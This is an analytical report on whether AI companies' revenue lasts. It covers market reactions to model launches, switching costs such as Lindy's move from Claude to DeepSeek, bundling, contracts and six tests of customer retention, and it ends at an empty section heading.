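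It's also hard to say how much of ChatGPT's lost share was due to Gemini 3 itself. Google was promoting Gemini across its products throughout the period, and might have won many of the same users with a weaker model. Part of the lost share went to Claude, which isn't a Google product. But ChatGPT might have had well over 1.2 billion users by now if Gemini 3 had flopped.

### Legal software shares fell before revenue could

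In late January 2026, Anthropic released 11 open-source plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its product for office work. One handled legal tasks such as reviewing contracts and sorting non-disclosure agreements. *After Anthropic, AI's low-calorie growth is over* (Monasterio, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that software, financial services and asset management companies lost about $285 billion of market value within days. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, fell as much as 18%. Shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents and company registration to small businesses, fell nearly 20%.

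Anthropic's run rate was between $9 billion and $14 billion at the time, so the fall in market value was at least 20 times what its customers were paying it in a year. Investors were guessing at what AI companies would do to many kinds of software over the following decade, and can't have been reacting to sales the plug-in had already taken.

Revenue would have taken much longer to fall, because law firms usually subscribe to research services for a year or more at a time. Contract review is also only part of a lawyer's work, and Thomson Reuters sells tax software and news as well as legal research.

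Monasterio doesn't give later revenue for Thomson Reuters or LegalZoom, and the fall in their share prices doesn't show what happened to it. Both companies publish quarterly accounts, but even steady revenue growth through 2026 would be only mildly reassuring, because Chegg's revenue also held up fairly well for a year. The most useful figure would be how much customers who were already paying in January 2026 spend after their next renewal.

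Several more launches have followed January's plug-in, so its effect will be almost impossible to isolate. On 17 September, OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) announced a version of its GPT-6 Astra model for legal work. A month later, Microsoft added more than 20 legal skills to its Copilot assistant. That made Microsoft the fourth AI giant in five months to build up a legal business, according to Ambrogi's *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (2026).

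The incumbents have also cooperated with these companies. OpenAI's launch included 26 plug-ins that connect ChatGPT to other companies' legal products. *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) lists Thomson Reuters among the suppliers, along with the legal AI startups Harvey and Legora. A lawyer might therefore start work in ChatGPT and still pay for Thomson Reuters' legal data. This would protect some of Thomson Reuters' revenue, but the lawyer would deal with OpenAI day to day instead.

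Harvey and Legora are in a more awkward position because they buy models from companies that now sell directly to lawyers. Investors still seem optimistic about legal AI startups. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) mentions $20 billion of combined valuations, but its headline suggests that the AI labs will "get the rent". The valuations don't show whether the investors' optimism is justified, and neither does Harvey's $100 million of ARR, which dates from five months before Anthropic's plug-in.

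An application company can also move its spending away from a supplier that starts to compete with it. Spellbook, the legal AI startup whose founder complained about inflated ARR, moved model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI. We don't know how much it moved, so we can't tell whether Anthropic would have noticed. This kind of protest is less useful now that OpenAI has its own legal product, because a startup that leaves Anthropic for OpenAI is still paying a competitor.

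### What a fall in the share price predicts

A share price reflects expected profits many years ahead, so it can fall sharply even when investors expect revenue to keep growing. For a company whose profits grow at a steady rate, a standard formula is

value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

A rival's launch can cut a company's share price sharply even if investors still expect its profits to grow every year. Suppose investors want a return of 9% a year and expect profits to grow 5% a year. They will pay 1 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05), or 25, times next year's profit. If the launch convinces them that profits will grow only 4.1% a year, they will pay about 20.4 times next year's profit, and the shares will fall 18%, the same as Thomson Reuters' worst drop.

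Investors might also think there is an 18% chance that the rival will make the company worthless and an 82% chance that nothing will change. The shares should again fall 18%. If the company then does fine, the lower price was still reasonable given those odds, so a single case can't show whether the market was right.

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, compared how share prices moved after two Chinese AI companies released new models, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both models were close to the best available and open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run them.

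| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | –1.5% | –1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | –3.0% | –3.1% |
| Nvidia | –17.0% | –4.6% |
| Alphabet | –4.2% | –6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | –0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | –17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | –35.1% |

The overall market fell by the same amount both times, but different stocks fell the most. R1 cost about 1/27 as much per token as OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek reported very low training costs. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed, and sold Nvidia shares. Kimi K3 was priced much closer to other leading models. One large set of tests cost 29% less to run on it than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga thinks investors saw K3 as adding another supplier at an existing price, which was worst for Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that sold similar models and had little other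 business.

Nvidia's shares fell 17%, but its revenue rose 86%, from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Cheaper models led people to use far more AI, and newer models also used more tokens for each task.

The American model companies' share of use eventually collapsed on at least one marketplace, OpenRouter. Taboga estimates weekly usage there, counting only the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

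| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | The four companies, trillion tokens | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

A year after R1, their share had barely moved. It then fell by nearly two-thirds in six months, while their usage almost tripled. The fall can't all be due to R1, because newer models had long since overtaken it. But it does show that three days of trading are a poor guide to when customers will switch, or to whom.

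The four companies' share of revenue probably fell much less than their share of tokens, because closed models cost more per token. If their models cost six to eight times as much as everyone else's, which is the price gap in the 2025 figures Taboga cites, 23% of the tokens would still bring in about two-thirds of the revenue. The gap may well have narrowed since, so this is a rough estimate.

Taboga warns against treating any of these price changes as the effect of a release. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also valuing chip companies lower for other reasons, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. The damage could also have been larger than the falls, because good news elsewhere could have hidden part of it. The same caution applies to the legal software companies, whose shares fell along with those of many companies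 that had nothing to do with law.

Zhipu's 35% share price fall is the most interesting forecast because it is too big to blame mainly on the general market. It may still be too early to judge whether that forecast was right. Moonshot ran short of computing power and had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3, so it could not have taken all of Zhipu's customers that summer even if they had wanted to leave. Anthropic also released a better model than Kimi K3 within days.

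Chegg shows that investors can correctly anticipate a company's decline before its revenue falls far. Its shares fell more than 19% in after-hours trading when it gave its February 2023 forecast, according to TipRanks' *CHGG Crumbles as Forecast Falls Flat*. They lost almost half their value in one day that May, when its chief executive said ChatGPT was affecting new sign-ups. Revenue fell only 7% that year, so the sell-off could have looked excessive at the end of 2023. By 30 June 2026 the shares were worth $1.01, according to FinancialContent's *Chegg, Inc. Common Stock (NYSE:CHGG) Stock Quote* (2026), which valued the company at about $113 million, or between six and seven months of its revenue.

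Chegg's shares fell after its management reported that fewer customers were signing up. Nvidia's fell because investors expected cheaper models to reduce demand for chips, but they didn't account for how much more people would use AI. Legal software shares also fell on a prediction. The prediction may be right, but that fall deserves less weight than one that followed a reported drop in sign-ups.

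### Free products and complete replacements

The table compares the four launches on three features that might explain why the results were so different.

| Incumbent | Did the rival replace the whole use? | Was it free or bundled? | Could the incumbent use the same technology? | What is known to have fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chegg | For most homework questions | Free, and built into Google search | Yes, by renting or building models | Revenue |
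| Jasper | For simple writing, less so for marketing teams | Free | Yes, it already rented OpenAI's models | Growth and valuation |
| ChatGPT | For most everyday uses | Free, and built into Google's products | Yes, OpenAI trains its own models | Share of users |
| Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom | For some legal tasks | Free plug-in for a paid product | Yes, by renting models | Share price |

Every incumbent could use the same technology, so access to it doesn't explain why some did well and others didn't. Chegg and Jasper were using OpenAI's models before ChatGPT appeared. Access to a good model probably helps a company avoid falling behind, but it gives customers no reason to keep paying once they can get the same thing elsewhere for less.

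A free and nearly complete replacement looks more dangerous, and Chegg's decline fits that, but ChatGPT kept growing even though Gemini was also free, bundled and able to do most of what ChatGPT does. Unlike Chegg, ChatGPT already had a free version, so Gemini couldn't undercut it for most users. The number of people using chatbots was also rising quickly, while students' willingness to pay for homework answers was disappearing, so Chegg could have kept its entire share of paid homework help and still lost most of its revenue.

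Chegg's case shows a problem with the usual advice to compare an incumbent with its direct competitors. Its traditional rivals included Course Hero and Quizlet, and beating them would not have saved it. An AI company could face the same problem if a free assistant built into Windows or Android became good enough to do the work the company now charges for. Its market share among paid products might then remain high until people stopped buying those products.

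Four famous cases can't establish a general rule, because people remember Chegg and Jasper for doing badly, and many other companies must have lost no customers to ChatGPT and never made the news. Legal software is the most useful case to follow, because lawyers were already paying both the incumbents and the startups before the big AI companies arrived. If customers replace only contract review and keep their research subscriptions, Thomson Reuters could lose some revenue without declining as much as Chegg did. If they also start using general assistants for research, the first clear sign should come when the subscriptions they held in January 2026 expire.

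## Which advantages hold when a rival has the better product

A law firm that finds a better research tool when its subscription expires still has to decide whether moving is worth the trouble. It would have to test the new tool, retrain its lawyers and rebuild whatever it had connected to the old one. Moving pays when

monthly gain × months the rival is expected to stay ahead > switching cost

where the gain includes both better work and lower bills. Suppose the rival's product is worth $2,000 a month more to the firm, which expects its current supplier to catch up in three months. The total gain is $6,000. That doesn't justify a $10,000 migration, but it does justify a $2,000 one.

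Frequent releases shorten leads, so customers facing an expensive move have good reason to wait. If the expected lead fell to six weeks, the gain would be $3,000, and only the cheap move would still pay. A customer who expects to come back should also count the cost of returning. At $4,000 each way, moving to the rival for three months and then returning would cost $8,000 and gain $6,000. Weiss (1994) provides some older evidence that buyers think ahead like this. It tested the economist Nathan Rosenberg's argument that expected improvements strongly influence whether companies adopt a new technology, and found support for it.

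The gain from switching usually grows with how much a customer uses AI, while part of the switching cost is fixed. A company with ten times the law firm's usage might gain $20,000 a month and recover a $10,000 migration cost in about two weeks. Switching costs may therefore protect a supplier's largest accounts the least, though large companies also tend to have more systems to move. They give almost no protection on new projects, where the customer has nothing to migrate.

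### What a migration involves

Model companies regularly retire old models, which forces customers to change their software. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) uses these retirements to measure how much work it takes to change models. Kim searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for changes that moved applications off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table gives medians for 3,931 of these changes.

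| How the application uses the model | Share of migrations | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it written instructions only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Lets it use tools or act as an agent | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Has it search stored documents | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a version trained further on its own data | 2% | 14 | 693 |

The typical change is tiny, although most of these applications moved to a newer model from the same company, and switching to a rival would probably take somewhat more work.

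When a model was retired, only 8% of the migrations that named the new model went to a different company, even though leaving should be easy when developers have to change their code anyway. Another 16% added a second company's model alongside the first. Kim concludes that retirements push customers to upgrade and cause few of them to leave.

This is good evidence of inertia, but weaker evidence that a supplier can keep customers when a rival is clearly better. Developers who preferred a rival may have left before the retirement, so they wouldn't appear in the data. Many open-source projects also spend very little on AI, and a programmer with a $15 monthly bill has little to gain from comparing suppliers.

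Businesses with paying customers have to do much more testing when they change models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company selling a question-answering system that has to replace its model roughly every 12 months. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, so the company has to adapt them to each candidate before it can compare them fairly. This work may be why older versions of open models stay in use beside newer ones, as *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found, though the paper cautions that a single snapshot of usage can't prove it.

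Coding agents can do some of this work. In Kim's data, 43% of the changes listed an AI coding assistant as a co-author. If an agent cut the law firm's $10,000 migration to $5,000, the same three-month lead would justify moving.

Translation software also helps customers switch models, because each model company expects requests in its own format. Connecting ten formats directly would take 90 one-way translators, but translating each to and from a common format would take only 20. *LLM-Rosetta* (Ding, 2026) presents free software that translates the main formats of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google this way. The software can make a request readable to a new model, but the customer still has to check whether the answers are good enough.

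### How switching costs affect prices and new customers

A switching cost is anything a buyer has invested in one seller and would have to spend again with another. Klemperer's examples in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) are learning a computer program and collecting an airline's frequent-flyer miles. If leaving costs a customer $300, the seller can eventually charge up to $300 more than a rival would. Sellers therefore compete for new customers with low prices and raise prices later, a pattern economists call "bargain-then-ripoff".

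Jon Gordner, who runs the startup Comment.io, told NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI sell subscriptions at a huge discount to hook customers (*American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, 2026). He said he would start evaluating Chinese and open-source models when the discounts end. If many customers plan to do the same, AI companies will spend heavily on discounts and may never be able to charge those customers high prices.

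Having many existing customers can also make a company reluctant to cut prices. Suppose an incumbent has 1,000 customers paying $100 a month, and a price of $80 would bring in 100 more. If it has to charge everyone the same price, it would lose $20,000 a month from existing customers and gain $8,000 from new ones. A new rival with no customers loses nothing by charging $80. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect, and it tends to shrink large market shares.

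*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) explains that switching costs discourage rivals from going after an incumbent's existing customers, but can encourage them to enter the market to serve new ones. In a fast-growing market like AI, a rival can become large without taking anyone's existing business, so an incumbent could keep most of its revenue and still lose the lead. If growth slowed, rivals would have to go after existing customers, and the incumbent's revenue would then depend on how well switching costs kept those customers from leaving.

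The fat-cat effect is probably weaker for model companies than for a shop with one posted price, because model companies negotiate discounts with large customers individually. They can offer a new customer a price of $80 while an existing customer pays $100, at least until the existing customer learns of the lower price.

Customers also learn how a particular model behaves, which makes its successor easier to adopt. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this mathematically, using a developer, a customer that adapts the developer's AI model, and a later rival. When this learning is strong enough, the developer does best by charging a low price at first, so that the customer uses its model heavily and learns how it behaves. If the customer can apply the same experience to a rival's model, the developer finds it harder to keep the customer. The result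 is theoretical, but it suggests that a good set of tests, which can be reused on a rival's model, is more useful to a customer than tricks for one model.

### Integration into work, and Lindy's move to DeepSeek

The most common argument for lasting revenue is that customers build an AI product into how they work. A company might have Claude Code check every software change before release, with its own permissions, security rules and links to other systems. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook argues that a better rival model won't displace a tool embedded this deeply. He says switching costs last, while a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months.

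Rolfes gives Anthropic 9 out of 10 for the durability of its moat, citing Claude Code's 54% share of corporate use of AI for coding. But a high share doesn't show that customers would find it hard to leave, and Rolfes says he assumed that Anthropic's ways of retaining customers are working. On OpenRouter, programmers abandoned old model versions faster than any other users did. Many of them moved to a newer Claude model, and large companies surely switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, but this behavior still suggests that quality leads matter in coding.

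Lindy is the best-known counterexample. It sells AI assistants that handle email and calendars, and at first relied mainly on Anthropic's models. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, told NPR that Anthropic was its largest expense, costing more than its payroll of over two dozen employees. In June 2026 he announced that Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4. He said the new model was ten times cheaper and had saved the company millions of dollars.

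Škvorc, an engineer at Lindy, gives a slightly different account in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, which says the company moved "most" of its traffic and still uses Claude Sonnet when a user selects it or a task needs a stronger model. DeepSeek handles all of the traffic Lindy set out to move, which may be what Crivello meant. Costs on that traffic fell by about 90%.

Changing the model's name in the code was easy, but Lindy had to test replacements in several stages. It first replayed real tasks on several models and found that the same model could score differently depending on which company hosted it. It then adjusted its instructions until DeepSeek's scores roughly matched the old setup's. Next, it gave the new model to a small percentage of users, including its own staff, and tracked for weeks whether they used the assistant less. An earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, had passed the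 first tests but failed with real users, one of whom said it felt as if the assistant had had brain surgery overnight.

A large bill can justify all this work. Suppose Lindy was paying $400,000 a month for the traffic it moved, and five engineers costing $20,000 a month each spent two months on the migration. The migration would cost $200,000 and save $360,000 a month, so Lindy would recover the cost in about 17 days. These figures are invented, but even if the saving were several times smaller, Lindy would recover the cost within a few months.

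DeepSeek won Lindy's business because it was good enough and much cheaper, not because it was better. A price advantage can outlast a performance lead, since a new Claude model doesn't remove it unless Anthropic also charges less. Crivello said he would switch back if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*. To match the saving, Anthropic would have to charge about a tenth of what it did.

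Little of the lost revenue went to a rival. For every $100 Lindy stopped paying its old suppliers, it paid about $10 to Atlas Cloud, which hosts DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek may have received nothing, because anyone can download its models and run them. A market-share chart based on revenue would hardly show who had won Lindy's business.

Sataua (2026), in *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models*, reports that companies besides Lindy are trying models from Alibaba and DeepSeek to cut costs. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company relied on Alibaba's Qwen. But Gordner, whose product is a document editor for programmers and AI agents, still uses American models. He says a small saving isn't worth two or three extra weeks of fixing a cheaper model's mistakes. Errors in his product may matter more than errors in a routine email.

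Many customers have passed up large savings. Taboga cites an estimate that moving work from closed to open models in 2025 would have saved the world economy about $25 billion a year. He attributes the premium customers paid to reliability, integration and the wish to avoid migration costs. Some of the premium must also reflect differences in quality that benchmarks miss, so the $25 billion isn't a measure of switching costs. The American companies' share of OpenRouter's tokens fell sharply during 2026, which suggests that many customers there were willing to switch.

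### Stored history and private data

A chatbot that remembers two years of conversations can give more personal answers than a new one. Taboga lists this history among the main switching costs because it is hard to move from one company to another.

The computing cost of moving a user's history to a new supplier is small. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a small model on a laptop with a history of 65,536 tokens. Processing the history from scratch took 48 seconds, 237 times as long as reusing a saved copy. A new supplier would have to do this only once, and would charge about 26 cents at $4 per million tokens. The greater obstacle is getting the history out of the old product in a useful form.

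Stored history also protects only the company that holds it. Lindy's users presumably kept their emails and preferences when Lindy switched from Anthropic's models, so their history gave them a reason to stay with Lindy but didn't help Anthropic keep Lindy as a customer.

Even a company whose whole product is stored records can lose customers. In July 2026 The Information discussed small firms that were leaving Salesforce for custom applications built with Claude. A firm with 20 employees has far less to move than a bank, so these departures are weak evidence that Salesforce's largest accounts will leave. But they suggest that coding agents are lowering the cost of leaving for customers who once had no affordable alternative.

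Private data can also improve the product itself. Google has its index of the web, Anthropic sees how businesses use Claude, and Cursor trained its own models on developers' choices. A rival can't buy the same record of corrections and satisfied customers.

A company with a weaker model may be able to copy some of a better model's advantage through distillation, which means training on the better model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Taboga, Anthropic linked about 3.4 million queries to Moonshot, aimed at reasoning, tool use and coding. Moonshot later reported that Kimi K3 had its strongest results in the same areas. The accusation is disputed, and Moonshot hasn't said whether it trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers.

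Taboga gives a reason why copying should work less well on long tasks. If an imitator has a chance ε of departing from the original model's behaviour at each step, its chance of doing so at least once in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, its chance of making at least one is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. An imitator's training examples show how the original model behaves when things go well, but not how the imitator can recover from its own mistakes. Still, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came second only to Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects. Either Moonshot relied mainly on its own training methods or the errors matter less than this calculation suggests.

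Data protects revenue only if it improves the product in a way customers will pay for. Chegg's large store of learning material didn't protect it from free chatbots.

### Network effects and bundling

A product has a direct network effect if each user benefits when others join, as with a telephone network. It has an indirect one if more users attract more add-ons, which make the product more useful. Klemperer explains that markets with these effects can "tip" to one product because customers join the one they expect to win, and by joining they help it win. A better product that arrives late may then fail.

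Chatbots have weak direct network effects, since a person gets much the same answer from Claude whether or not any friends use it. Indirect network effects are more plausible. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Xu and colleagues. A developer choosing an open model might prefer Qwen because so many versions exist, but Alibaba earns money only if the developer also buys something such as hosting.

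There don't seem to be good measurements of how much these effects protect revenue in AI markets. ChatGPT is an important counterexample to tipping, because Gemini and Claude gained share even though ChatGPT had far more users than any other assistant. People can use several assistants at once, so they don't have to guess which will win.

Bundling is a more convincing advantage. Customers usually buy a complete service, which includes the model, the software around it, search, computing power and promises about reliability. Taboga points out that publishing a model's weights gives customers only one of these parts. Farrell and Klemperer note that buying from several suppliers has costs, which favours companies with a full range of products. For example, a rival that offers only a better model than Claude Opus would not satisfy a customer who also wants a cheaper, faster model and a coding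 tool on the same bill.

Google's bundling must have helped Gemini gain on ChatGPT, but Microsoft had similar advantages with GitHub Copilot and still lost work to Claude Code. Bundling gets customers to try a product, and may keep them if the product is nearly as good as the alternative. It seems to help much less when a rival offers a new kind of product.

### Contracts, approval and trust

Contracts with minimum spending discourage customers from leaving. A company that has promised to pay $5,000 a month owes that money until the contract ends, so it can't save it by switching to a cheaper rival, and a second product would have to be much better to be worth paying for as well. This protection ends on the renewal date, and contracts cover only a small part of Anthropic's expected sales.

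Being an approved supplier can be a longer-lasting advantage, because banks, hospitals and governments want records of how a supplier handles data, a right to inspect it and a company they can hold liable. Downloaded weights come with none of these. Moonshot also faces specific doubts because an earlier Kimi model disclosed one user's résumé to a stranger. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted similar restrictions that July.

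However, a customer can buy a Chinese model from an American company. Lindy's version of DeepSeek runs in the United States, and the hosting company can sign the contracts and look after the data. A cheap model can therefore benefit from customers' trust in its host. Some risk remains, because the model may still behave in ways its developer chose during training.

In Kim's data, customters whose applications broke were no more likely to switch supplier. Anthropic often gives only about 60 days' notice before retiring a model. An estimated 89% of migrations from its retired models came after the shutdown date, and 63% of the late migrations in a checked sample mentioned something breaking. Yet across all three model companies, 7% of the applications that reported a breakage switched supplier, the same share as among those that didn't. Customers may stay because they trust the supplier to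 do better next time, or because they just want the quickest repair.

### Computing power

A company with the best model can't take a rival's customers unless it has enough chips to serve them. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions soon after releasing Kimi K3. The model was also slow, producing about 33 tokens a second, compared with 73 for Claude Fable 5.

Open weights weaken this protection as well, because other companies can host a popular model when its developer runs out of capacity. A company can also rent its computing power from a competitor. Anthropic has a contract for more than 220,000 chips until May 2029 with SpaceX, which owns both a competing model developer and Cursor. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion, or two and a half to four months of rent, so the switching cost protects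 Anthropic's competitor.

### Freedom to use any supplier's models

An application company that can use any model doesn't have to guess which supplier will lead next. It can send difficult work to the best model and routine work to the cheapest, and it can threaten to switch suppliers when it negotiates prices. Lindy is an example of how valuable this flexibility can be.

Few companies seem to have prepared to switch models. In the migrations that Kim studied, 3% were in software that already had a layer for switching between models. Another 4% added one during the migration, and the rest just replaced the old model's name.

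A supplier can take away an application company's freedom to choose among models, as OpenAI did when it withdrew from Cursor. Open models are safer because the developer can't recall weights that others have downloaded. But if every application company can rent the same models, the freedom to choose doesn't set any of them apart.

### Whether applications can last

Monasterio, who runs the insurance AI company Kalepa, expects the model companies to replace many applications. He says startups with no real edge live on "low-calorie growth", and that a leading model could rebuild some of their products from a single prompt, now or within six months. Model companies need enough revenue to pay for enormous computing commitments, so they have a strong reason to enter their customers' markets. He expects companies with private data, trusted products, network effects or physical assets to do better.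 This prediction favors companies like his own, since data and trust matter a lot in insurance.

Škvorc is more optimistic about applications and expects model companies' margins to come under pressure instead. Each time a cheaper model becomes good enough for another kind of work, an application company can move that work to it and keep the saving. He thinks model companies are partly becoming sellers of a commodity, but compares them to airlines, which can be very large businesses despite fierce competition. Lindy depends on his being right, because it set its prices on the assumption that models would keep getting cheaper.

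Both could be right about different stages. Suppose an application company charges $50 a month and pays $30 for models, leaving a gross profit of $20. It switches to a model that costs $3, and its gross profit rises to $47. A model company then launches a similar assistant for $25. If the application company matches that price, its gross profit falls to $22, close to the original $20, and its customers get nearly all of the saving. It can charge more than $25 only if customers have some other reason to stay.

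Lindy has to find such a reason, because Google and Microsoft already run the email and calendars that its assistant manages. An insurance company that has spent a year testing Kalepa's software has more to lose by switching. These examples support Monasterio's view for general office tools and suggest that specialised applications have a better chance of keeping customers, though he gives no retention figures for either kind.

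PitchBook's claim that switching costs last is about large companies' coding tools, so Lindy's case doesn't refute it. PitchBook sells research to investors and has less at stake than Monasterio or Škvorc, but its argument for Anthropic relies on customers who have mostly been buying for less than two years. Kharazian of Ramp told NPR that he expects American model companies to respond to Chinese competition, which could mean lower prices or good open models of their own. They might then keep more of their customers but earn less from each.

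The spread of free software in the 1990s is an encouraging precedent for the AI industry as a whole. Taboga recalls that free web-server software helped create the commercial internet, which increased demand for paid databases and cloud computing. Microsoft, once hostile to the free operating system Linux, now supports it on its cloud. But companies whose main product had a free substitute could still suffer large losses. A model company that sells mostly tokens is more exposed than one that also owns the tools, the customer's records and the contract.

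## How to tell lasting growth from a temporary surge

Next month's revenue is this month's revenue, less churn, plus new sales. A revenue chart shows only the total, so a company that loses customers quickly but keeps finding new ones can have the same curve as a company that loses almost none.

### Two companies that both grow 20% a month

Two hypothetical companies each take in $10 million this month, and both have grown 20% a month for years. The first loses 10% of its revenue every month and the second loses 2%.

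| | Loses 10% a month | Loses 2% a month |
|---|---|---|
| New sales needed next month | $3.0m | $2.2m |
| Revenue from customers of less than a year | 97% | 91% |
| Monthly revenue in a year if new sales stop now | $2.8m (28%) | $7.8m (78%) |
| Monthly revenue in a year if new sales stay level | $24.4m | $31.5m |
| Highest revenue that level sales can support | $30m | $110m |

The second row follows from how small the companies were a year ago, when each took in 1 ÷ 1.2¹², or about 11%, of what it takes in now. Customers who have stayed for at least a year supply whatever is left of that:

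share from customers of a year or more = ((1 − monthly churn) ÷ (1 + monthly growth))¹²

The result is 3% for the first company and 9% for the second. Neither has faced many annual renewals.

Even when growth slows, the two companies are hard to tell apart for a while. If each keeps winning the same amount of new business every month, both will more than double their revenue within a year. By then the first will be close to its ceiling of $30 million, where it would lose $3 million a month, as much as it gains from new sales. The second will still have most of its growth ahead.

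Annual contracts hide churn even more. Suppose a third company grows 20% a month, its customers all sign for a year, and half of them leave at each renewal. Little of its revenue comes up for renewal in any month, because it had so few customers a year earlier. It would report losing about 1.3% of its revenue a month, which looks like annual retention of 86% when the true figure is 50%.

Anthropic seems to be an exception to this pattern, since most of its recent revenue probably came from customers who were already paying a year earlier.

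### Six tests

Anyone who can see a company's records, such as an investor or a large customer negotiating a contract, can ask for much better evidence than a revenue chart.

| Test | What to ask for | What would count against durability |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue retention by cohort | Monthly revenue from each starting group of customers for at least a year, with and without increases | Gross retention far below the 70% typical of expensive AI products, or newer groups keeping less than older ones did at the same age |
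| Renewal at full price | The same customers' payments before and after a discount, free credit or first contract ended | Many customers leave, or cut back so much that their total payments fall |
| Revenue under contract | Minimum payments still owed, by due date, with the cancellation terms | The minimums cover only a few months of current revenue |
| Margin without subsidies | Gross margin with free users included and all computing priced at market rates | The margin is negative, or positive only because someone else pays for computing |
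| Dependence on a few customers | Revenue from the five largest customers and the largest 1%, by industry | A cutback in one industry would wipe out the company's profit |
| Share of each customer's AI spending | What the same customers pay this supplier and each of its rivals | The share falls among customers the supplier already had |

A company can make its cohort retention look higher by measuring from a later month. The venture capital firm a16z treats the third month as the natural starting point, because by then most people who were only trying the product have left. In the earlier example of 100 companies paying for a coding assistant, 80 were still paying after three months and 72 after twelve, so retention at month twelve is 72% measured from the start and 90% measured from month three. The later start is a fair way to judge committed customers, but a company that spent money winning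 all 100 should also report the 72%.

Very small cohorts are unreliable too. Poyar left out companies with less than $250,000 of ARR because early startups have so few customers up for renewal. Estimates made without any cohort data can be badly wrong. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, PitchBook (2026) put its net retention at 140% to 170%, which it called conservative. The definitions may differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain the large gap between this estimate and the prospectus figure.

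Renewal at full price matters most for products that customers got used to at a subsidised or fixed price. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that many GitHub Copilot users were shocked by the cost of heavy use when GitHub moved to usage-based billing. Uber spent its annual Claude Code budget in four months and then capped employees' use of AI. That was three times the planned rate, so if the cap brought spending back to that rate, Anthropic would lose two-thirds of its Claude Code revenue from Uber and still count Uber as a customer.

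This test can mislead when prices are falling. A customer that renews at today's list price may be paying less per token than it did with last year's discount, so its renewal is weak evidence that it would have paid the old full price.

Contracted revenue is the easiest of the six measures to inflate. If a customer spending $1 million a month gets a 20% discount for promising to spend at least $500,000 a month, the supplier can report $6 million of contracted revenue for the next year, up from none. If the customer's usage stays the same, the supplier's actual revenue for the year falls from $12 million to $9.6 million. Contracted revenue can also understate how much revenue will last, because customers without contracts may be happy to stay.

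Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before the filing, called gross margin the number that most separates optimists from pessimists about AI labs. Subsidies can come from suppliers and owners as well as investors. For example, SpaceX's partnership with Cursor included $8.5 billion of free computing. A margin that counted this computing as free would be weak evidence of whether Cursor's customers pay enough to cover the cost of serving them.

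Dependence on a few customers is a problem for the whole industry. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) reports that 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn there. If that 1% cut its spending by a quarter, the other 99% would have to double theirs to make up for it. Most of these large spenders are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so a fall in startup funding could make many of them cut back at once. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, which would make revenue depend less on programmers if it lasts.

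A reseller can make revenue look more concentrated than it is, because it counts as one customer but may serve thousands. Old figures can also mislead. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* says that Cursor and GitHub Copilot supply close to a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. That can't be true of the first nine months of 2026, when no customer supplied more than 10%.

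A supplier's share of each customer's AI spending comes closest to measuring whether a rival is winning, but only if the analyst knows what the customer pays all its AI suppliers. Market estimates can't replace that information because they cover very different kinds of spending. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four well-known figures for 2025, which range from $37 billion for American businesses' spending on generative AI to $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. A supplier with $5 billion of revenue would have 14% of the smallest figure and 0.3% of the largest.

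Claude's share of a customer's AI budget can fall even if the customer has no intention of leaving, for example when it starts buying AI video tools. It is better to compare spending on the same kind of work, such as programming.

### How to study a rival's launch

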